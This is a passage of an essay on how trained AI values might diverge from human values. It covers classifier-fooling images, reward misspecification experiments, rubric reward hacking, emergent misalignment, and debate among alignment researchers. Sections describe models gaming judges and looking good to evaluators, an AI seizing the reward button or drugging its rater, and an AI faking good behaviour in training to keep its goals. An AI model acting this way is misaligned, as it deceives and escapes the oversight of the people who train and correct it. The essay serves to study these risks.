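This matters because reasonable distributions can give very different shares, from practically none to nearly all in the examples above. A few results hold for every distribution. If value is a weighted sum of good things and no weight is wrong by more than 80%, the catastrophic share is zero. If value is a product, the share is at least the chance that the agent omits something.

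Moorhouse and MacAskill face the same difficulty with futures. They appeal to a "pseudo-objective" distribution, that of an imaginary judge who is much better informed than we are but can't predict chaotic details. This way they don't have to assume a single objective distribution or rely on whatever the reader happens to believe. For value functions, such a judge would know how developers train AI systems and which mistakes the training tends to produce. Nobody could work that out just from knowing what people value.

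## Would a trained AI system omit a component or misjudge its weight?

Developers give an AI system values by training it, so its likely errors are those that training tends to produce. Grace expects these errors to be milder than those of someone who tries to write values down. A person describing a face may forget to mention nostrils, just as the imagined writers in the classic examples forget boredom. A machine learning system trained on many faces also learns them imperfectly, but Grace thinks most of the faces it draws would look very much like faces. A system that learned values this way would seldom miss a whole component.

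Wentworth replied that a network can become very good at predicting images without judging similarity as people do. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought networks were good at learning what counts as similar. He blamed their known mistakes on image datasets, which he said lead them to learn concepts that predict well but aren't the ones people care about. He expected that if a network could also touch things, hear them and see how they respond, it would learn roughly the human concept of a tree, though presumably not of a Christmas tree.

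Wentworth agreed about trees but argued that nobody knows which measure of similarity is right for values, so nobody could check whether a network had learned it. Shah answered that he was predicting what would happen, not claiming that anyone could verify it. Wentworth compared this to building the world's largest bridge. An engineer with data on millions of earlier bridges might expect a standard design to stand, but would still want to simulate the new one. Both could be right, since a trained system might have nearly human values even if nobody could confirm it beforehand. Shah also accepted that freezing a system's learned values and then making it far more capable would be reasonably likely to turn out badly.

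Another commenter's proposed test is to find the image that a classifier scores highest as a cat and see whether it looks like a cat to people. If it does, then by analogy a trained system's perfect utopia might also be pretty good.

### What does the most cat-like image look like?

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) describes a version of this test. Its researchers repeatedly adjusted an image's pixels to raise the classifier's score for some class, such as an animal. The classifier was soon more than 99.99% confident about images that nobody could recognize. When the optimization starts from a real photograph, it generally produces a grainy version of that photograph, according to Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*

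A colour image 224 pixels on each side consists of 150,528 numbers, and photographs are a tiny part of all the images those numbers could form. Training teaches the classifier to score photographs correctly but barely constrains how it scores other images. The gradient of a classifier's score is the direction in which changing the pixels raises the score fastest. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret, who showed that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. Two classifiers could therefore do equally well on every test photograph but send an optimizer in completely different directions.

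These images show that the classifier has put the boundary of "cat" in the wrong place, far from any photograph it was trained on. This error is neither a deletion nor a reweighting.

Other images fail in a way closer to deletion. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, reports that optimizers produce more recognizable images if researchers also reward resemblance to natural ones. But many of these images still lack overall coherence, including one made to score highly as a bell pepper. An optimizer can raise the score just by adding more of the small features that distinguish the class, so their overall arrangement hardly affects it.

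Later results are more encouraging for Grace. In adversarial training, developers slightly alter each training image to mislead the network, then teach it to classify the altered images correctly. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) shows that changing an image to raise such a network's score adds features that people recognize, and that one classifier can handle a variety of image-making tasks. Kaur and colleagues found the same with randomized smoothing, another way to make classifiers resist small changes, which suggests that the resistance itself matters more than how developers achieve it.

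Adversarial training can also bring a network's measure of similarity closer to ours. In a common test, people choose which of two images is more like a reference image. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that adversarially trained networks predicted these choices much better than ordinary ones. This partly answers Wentworth, but the test is possible only because people can look at the images and compare them, which they can't do with possible futures of the universe.

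An ordinary network can sometimes produce good images too, if the optimizer searches differently. CLIP, a network from OpenAI, scores how well an image matches a caption. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) confirmed that adjusting pixels directly to raise CLIP's score produces noise. They then built each image as a sum of layers with resolutions from a single pixel to 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers together while randomly shifting the image and adding noise. This produced natural-looking images of volcanoes and Cambridge streets, although nobody had trained CLIP to make images.

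CLIP therefore contained a lot of knowledge about volcanoes all along, and whether an optimizer used it depended on the search. But Fort and Whitaker had to supply the knowledge that natural images have structure at every scale, and nobody has a comparable description of good futures. Fort and Whitaker also penalized images that resembled text, because the images otherwise tended to spell out the caption instead of showing what it described. Some versions of CLIP were particularly bad at producing images, for no obvious reason.

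Grace's comparison is about drawing faces, which doesn't require finding the most face-like image possible. A system that draws typical faces is more like an agent that chooses at random from its better options than like a full optimizer. Another commenter objected that a face generator has nothing working against it, while a maximizer would look for bugs in its own model of morality and exploit them. The evidence from images supports Grace on typical examples, but it supports the objection on extreme ones unless developers take special precautions.

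### Nine wrong rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early experiment that included both deletion and reweighting, which lets us compare the two. They trained agents in four simulated tasks by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The agents learned from nine flawed versions of the true reward, and the researchers then measured how well they did by the true one. In the main test, they enlarged the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

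| Task | Flaw in the reward | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Wrong weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Substitution | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Limited scope | Yes | Yes |
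| COVID-19 policy | Penalizes harm to health too little | Wrong weight | No | No |
| COVID-19 policy | Ignores political cost | Deletion | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (a video game) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Addition | No | No |
| Insulin treatment | Uses health risk instead of cost | Substitution | Yes | No |

Only one of the four wrong weights lowered the true reward, compared with four of the other five errors. This fits the allocation model, in which small errors in the weights cause little loss. But Pan and colleagues report that when they trained the Riverraid agent for longer with too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell. If we count that case, two of the four wrong weights were harmful.

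The only pure deletion in the table is the COVID-19 task, in which an agent set the strictness of social distancing for a simulated population modelled on Austin, Texas. Its reward included health and the economy but left out politics. Larger networks learned to impose restrictions early, before hospitals filled up, which kept both infections and average restrictions low. The public would have faced strict rules with no visible emergency, which Pan and colleagues think could cause unrest. Leaving out this important component did not come close to creating a worthless future.

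The substitutions produced stranger behaviour. In the traffic task, some cars had to join a busy highway from a side road. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Larger ones kept their cars stopped on the side road because this let the many cars already on the highway go faster. Average speed rose, but so did average commuting time, because the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

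In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the safer treatment cost more overall. At those prices, the treatment must have used over 4,200 extra units of insulin for each visit it prevented. Some patients would willingly pay the extra cost, so whether the agent had the wrong values depends on whose values we treat as the true ones.

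The harm from the wrong weight doesn't contradict the earlier limit on losses, because that limit applies to weighted sums of good things and the traffic reward consists of penalties. Pan and colleagues didn't match the errors by size, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a deletion is worse than a reweighting of the same size.

In most cases the flawed reward was strongly and positively correlated with the true one, even when optimizing it did harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reused three of the four tasks and again found that optimizing a reward could do harm even if it correlated with the true reward under ordinary behaviour. It also found that keeping an agent's individual actions close to those of a trusted agent isn't always enough to prevent this. Keeping the situations it reaches close to those the trusted agent reaches works better, presumably because small differences in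 many actions can add up to a very different outcome.

### Rubrics with missing criteria

Many developers now use rubrics to train language models on questions that have no single correct answer. A rubric is a checklist of weighted criteria. A second model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric is close to a value function with its components and weights written down, so we can see what it omits.

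In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions. A panel of three leading models then compared its answers with those it gave before training. In the medical run with a strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

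The trained model's answers became more complete by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, but less accurate and less relevant by about 1 point each, and less concise by almost 3 points. Overall quality fell by about 1 point, which is a serious loss but far from a total one.

This error is partly a deletion, because the rubrics often didn't mention relevance or conciseness. It is also partly a reweighting, because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. Rubrics written by doctors had a similar but smaller imbalance, with 76% of the weight for inclusion. If this applies to values in general, written lists will tend to omit more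 things to avoid than things to seek. Mahmoud and colleagues call this part of their evidence correlational, and they didn't repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary.

They also trained the model with a weaker judge and the same rubrics. The weaker judge often gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion or merely discussed the right topic. These are boundary errors, since the list and the weights stayed the same.

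| Subject | Fall in overall quality, strong judge | Fall in overall quality, weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.95 | 2.26 |
| Science | 0.31 | 1.65 |

Switching to the weaker judge more than doubled the loss in medicine and made it about five times as large in science. In this experiment, a poor understanding of the criteria caused more loss than the flaws in the list.

Even a judge with the right criteria, weights and boundaries can give the wrong reward if the formula combines them badly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that under the usual weighted sum, an answer can miss a critical criterion and make up the points on easier ones. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives 4 points for the correct dose and 1 point for each of six minor details. An answer with all the details and the wrong dose scores 6 out of 10, while one with the correct dose and a single detail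 scores 5. In the allocation model, the value of *r* is wrong because the rubric lets other components replace an essential one. Once the model learns that the critical criterion is hard to satisfy, the effect resembles a deletion.

Some proposed remedies are suited to particular errors. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises individual criteria and changes the weights of groups of criteria during training, so it can address both omitted components and misjudged weights.

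*Rubric Dropout* (2026) deliberately leaves out a different random selection of rubric criteria at each training step. Deletion is dangerous when it is permanent, but here a criterion missing from one step will be back in others, so the method needn't remove any component from the model's values. If each criterion is missing a fifth of the time, it still counts in four-fifths of the steps, and the criteria's relative weights stay roughly the same on average. The changing selection also makes it harder for the model to exploit any one version of the rubric.

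### Rewards for things nobody wanted

Training can also add a component. People who rate answers may prefer longer or more flattering ones without thinking these qualities make an answer better. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents this with a learned reward of the form

*αq* + (1 − *α*)*s*

Here *q* is the true quality of an answer, *s* is a spurious feature that the raters rewarded, and *α* (alpha) is the share of the reward that tracks quality.

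We can work out how much harm this does. Suppose that *q* and *s* both lie between 0 and 1, and that the best possible answer has a quality of 1. An optimizer will give up quality only if it gains enough of the spurious feature in return, so the loss of quality is at most

(1 − *α*)/*α*

If a tenth of the reward is spurious, the loss is at most 11%. A catastrophic loss requires more than 47% of the reward to be spurious. These bounds hold only if the spurious feature has a maximum. If *s* can reach 100, a worthless answer with that score earns more reward than a perfect answer without the feature, even when *α* is 0.99. Whether an unwanted addition is harmless therefore depends on how far an optimizer can increase it.

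*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that large models with flawed rewards rarely fail at the task completely, but learn to look good to whoever evaluates them. For an agent that cares about its evaluations, this substitutes the appearance of quality for quality itself. Small samples of its work might look excellent, which makes the error hard to notice and to classify from behaviour alone.

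### Narrow training with broad effects

A small amount of extra training can change a model much more than its developers intended. In emergent misalignment, a model trained further on one narrow task, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that this happens in models of many kinds and sizes. It can happen even when training is limited to a rank-one adapter, which is a very simple change to a network's parameters.

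A change like this is closer to several components going wrong together than to the loss of one component or slight errors in all of them.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage from narrow training is broad but uneven across questions, so it doesn't simply reverse all of a model's values. They could predict much of this pattern from the network's internal activity before that training. The original model therefore seems to determine which kinds of behaviour will change together.

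Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) confirms that narrow training can cause it but finds it very sensitive to minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this apparent recovery came from differences in answer length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly switch models between good and bad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds that scores for the same answers can change substantially with a different judge or threshold, and may not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

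In these experiments, researchers chose the training data to produce bad behaviour. The results show that a large correlated error is possible, but not how often ordinary training would cause one.

### Have language models lost the taste for variety?

Yudkowsky's best-known example is a mind that repeats one experience forever. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that trained models also repeat themselves, and that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, the answers formed two main clusters.

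*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this. It gives five lines of evidence against the metaphor example and argues that the original comparison's thresholds were too low to distinguish a real collapse in variety from other explanations. Answers to the same request will resemble one another partly because the request is the same, and models may share a style without sharing ideas.

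Even a clear result wouldn't show that a model lacks anything like boredom. Each of the 50 requests starts a new conversation, so the model has no record of the other 49. A poet who forgot each reader might give them all the same favourite metaphor while still valuing variety.

A component is more likely to be missing from the reward. If a judge scores answers one at a time, the reward can't include variety across answers, and a slight preference can then remove most of that variety. Suppose a model gives two metaphors equally often, and the reward for one is 0.1 higher. A Boltzmann optimizer with a power of 10 will choose the higher-reward one 73% of the time, and with a power of 50 it will choose it more than 99% of the time. The judge can't notice the loss because no single answer gets worse.

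### Comparing models' values with people's

The clearest sign of reweighting comes from *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), which compares the morals that people and language models draw from the same stories and sorts them by the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The models over-represented values that were already common in people's morals, such as security and benevolence, and under-represented rarer ones, such as power, achievement and hedonism. All of these values still appeared, so this looks much more like reweighting than deletion.

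Exaggerating the common values in this way might do little harm. In the product form of the allocation model, the agent kept 95% of the attainable value even when it allocated half as much to novelty as it should have.

How often a value appears in story morals is only a rough guide to how much it weighs in decisions, though. A comparison of ten weights would also miss whatever people expressed in morals that fit none of the ten values. When GPT-4o did the sorting, 36% of people's morals fell into this group, compared with under 3% of the models' morals. Gemini put the human figure at only 5%, so the size of the gap depends on which model does the sorting.

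*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses the same ten values. It scores each value by combining the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers in the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire. Answers can count for or against a value, so strong opposing answers may cancel and look like indifference. A method limited to ten values can find differences in their weights, but it can't discover an eleventh that people have and the model lacks. If most measurements use such fixed lists, reweighting will appear more common than it is.

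### Knowing human values and being moved by them

A con artist can know exactly what a victim cares about and feel no wish to protect it. Similarly, a language model may know human values almost perfectly and answer ethical questions very well, but give those values no weight when deciding what to do.

Yudkowsky says critics have misread him on this point. In a 2024 note, he denies ever arguing that a superintelligence would struggle to understand human values. His argument was about how much information developers would have to get into the system's goals.

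Matthew Barnett, who had criticized Yudkowsky's institute the year before, replied that his claim was different. He argued that systems like GPT-4 can judge how good an outcome is about as reliably as a fairly thoughtful person, which gives developers a usable and fairly accurate measure of human values that they lacked in 2007. In his view, developers can now reward an AI for doing well by this measure and no longer need to get it to care about something enormously complicated.

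Yudkowsky objected that nobody can connect such a measure directly to an AI's goals. The measure has to exist physically somewhere, perhaps as a person who presses a button, and a capable AI could discover that drugging the person or seizing the button also produces the reward. Barnett expects people to keep control of the evaluation, partly because judging work is usually easier than doing it. They therefore disagree more about how training uses a model's knowledge of human values than about whether the model has that knowledge.

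Another participant accepted that models handle human values well in text but doubted that this would carry over to a robot. A robot would have far more opportunities to exploit small differences between its values and ours. Images that fool classifiers are a reason to take this doubt seriously, because a robot with the right principles could still misidentify what is in front of it.

Researchers can partly measure the difference between knowing criteria and being motivated by them. Mahmoud and colleagues had their model write answers while it could see the rubric, then checked how likely it was to write the same answers without it. A small gap in likelihood means the model already does unprompted what it would do if told the criteria. With a strong judge, the gap kept shrinking throughout training, but with a weak judge it stopped shrinking or grew again partway through, even as the reward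 continued to rise. By then, the model was learning to satisfy the judge without getting closer to the behaviour the criteria described.

### How far would trained goals miss?

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares expect trained goals to miss human values by a wide margin. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but people ended up wanting sweet food and sex, and later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. They think an AI would likewise acquire a messy mix of preferences that led to good results in training and to something very different once it had more options. The error would then combine substitutions, additions and misplaced boundaries, and fixing any one of them would achieve little.

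The substitutions in the traffic task and the images that fool classifiers support part of this account. The comparison with evolution may overstate the problem, because natural selection couldn't inspect people's desires or retrain them after a mistake. The comparison also doesn't show that the result would be worthless. People still care about their children, even though they also care about many things that selection never favoured directly.

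A different argument relies on the complexity of human values. If developers can't steer an AI towards particular goals, simple goals are more likely to emerge than complicated ones, so the AI probably won't have ours. One critic pointed out that this reasoning would make almost any particular goal unlikely. A value function that takes 100 bits to specify has about a one in 10³⁰ chance of emerging if every bit is random, and human values surely take more than that. But training doesn't choose functions at random, and developers already get networks to compute very complicated ones, including good judgments about human values. On this view, the hard part is making such a function the AI's goal.

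Deception could make the error larger still. Another reply to Grace concerns an AI that behaves well in training only so that it can keep its goals and pursue them later. Its behaviour would then reveal little about those goals, and training would no longer push them closer to human values. The goals might be completely different from human values rather than slightly wrong. Grace's comparison with faces wouldn't apply, because the AI would only be producing what it knew we wanted to see.

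Shah doesn't think an AI has to estimate human values and optimize for them. He would prefer a system that tries to help, just as a personal assistant can help without knowing everything their employer values. Wentworth doubts that this avoids the problem, because "help" and "want" may be as hard to define as "value".

Carlsmith argues in his 2025 essay that an AI with quite alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Its concept of honesty might differ from ours in strange cases that never arise, as a classifier's concept of a cat does. Safety depends on how the AI behaves in the cases it meets, which would include any opportunity to seize power. This standard is much easier to meet than having values good enough to optimize the universe, but developers still have to get the AI to meet it in situations they can't safely rehearse.
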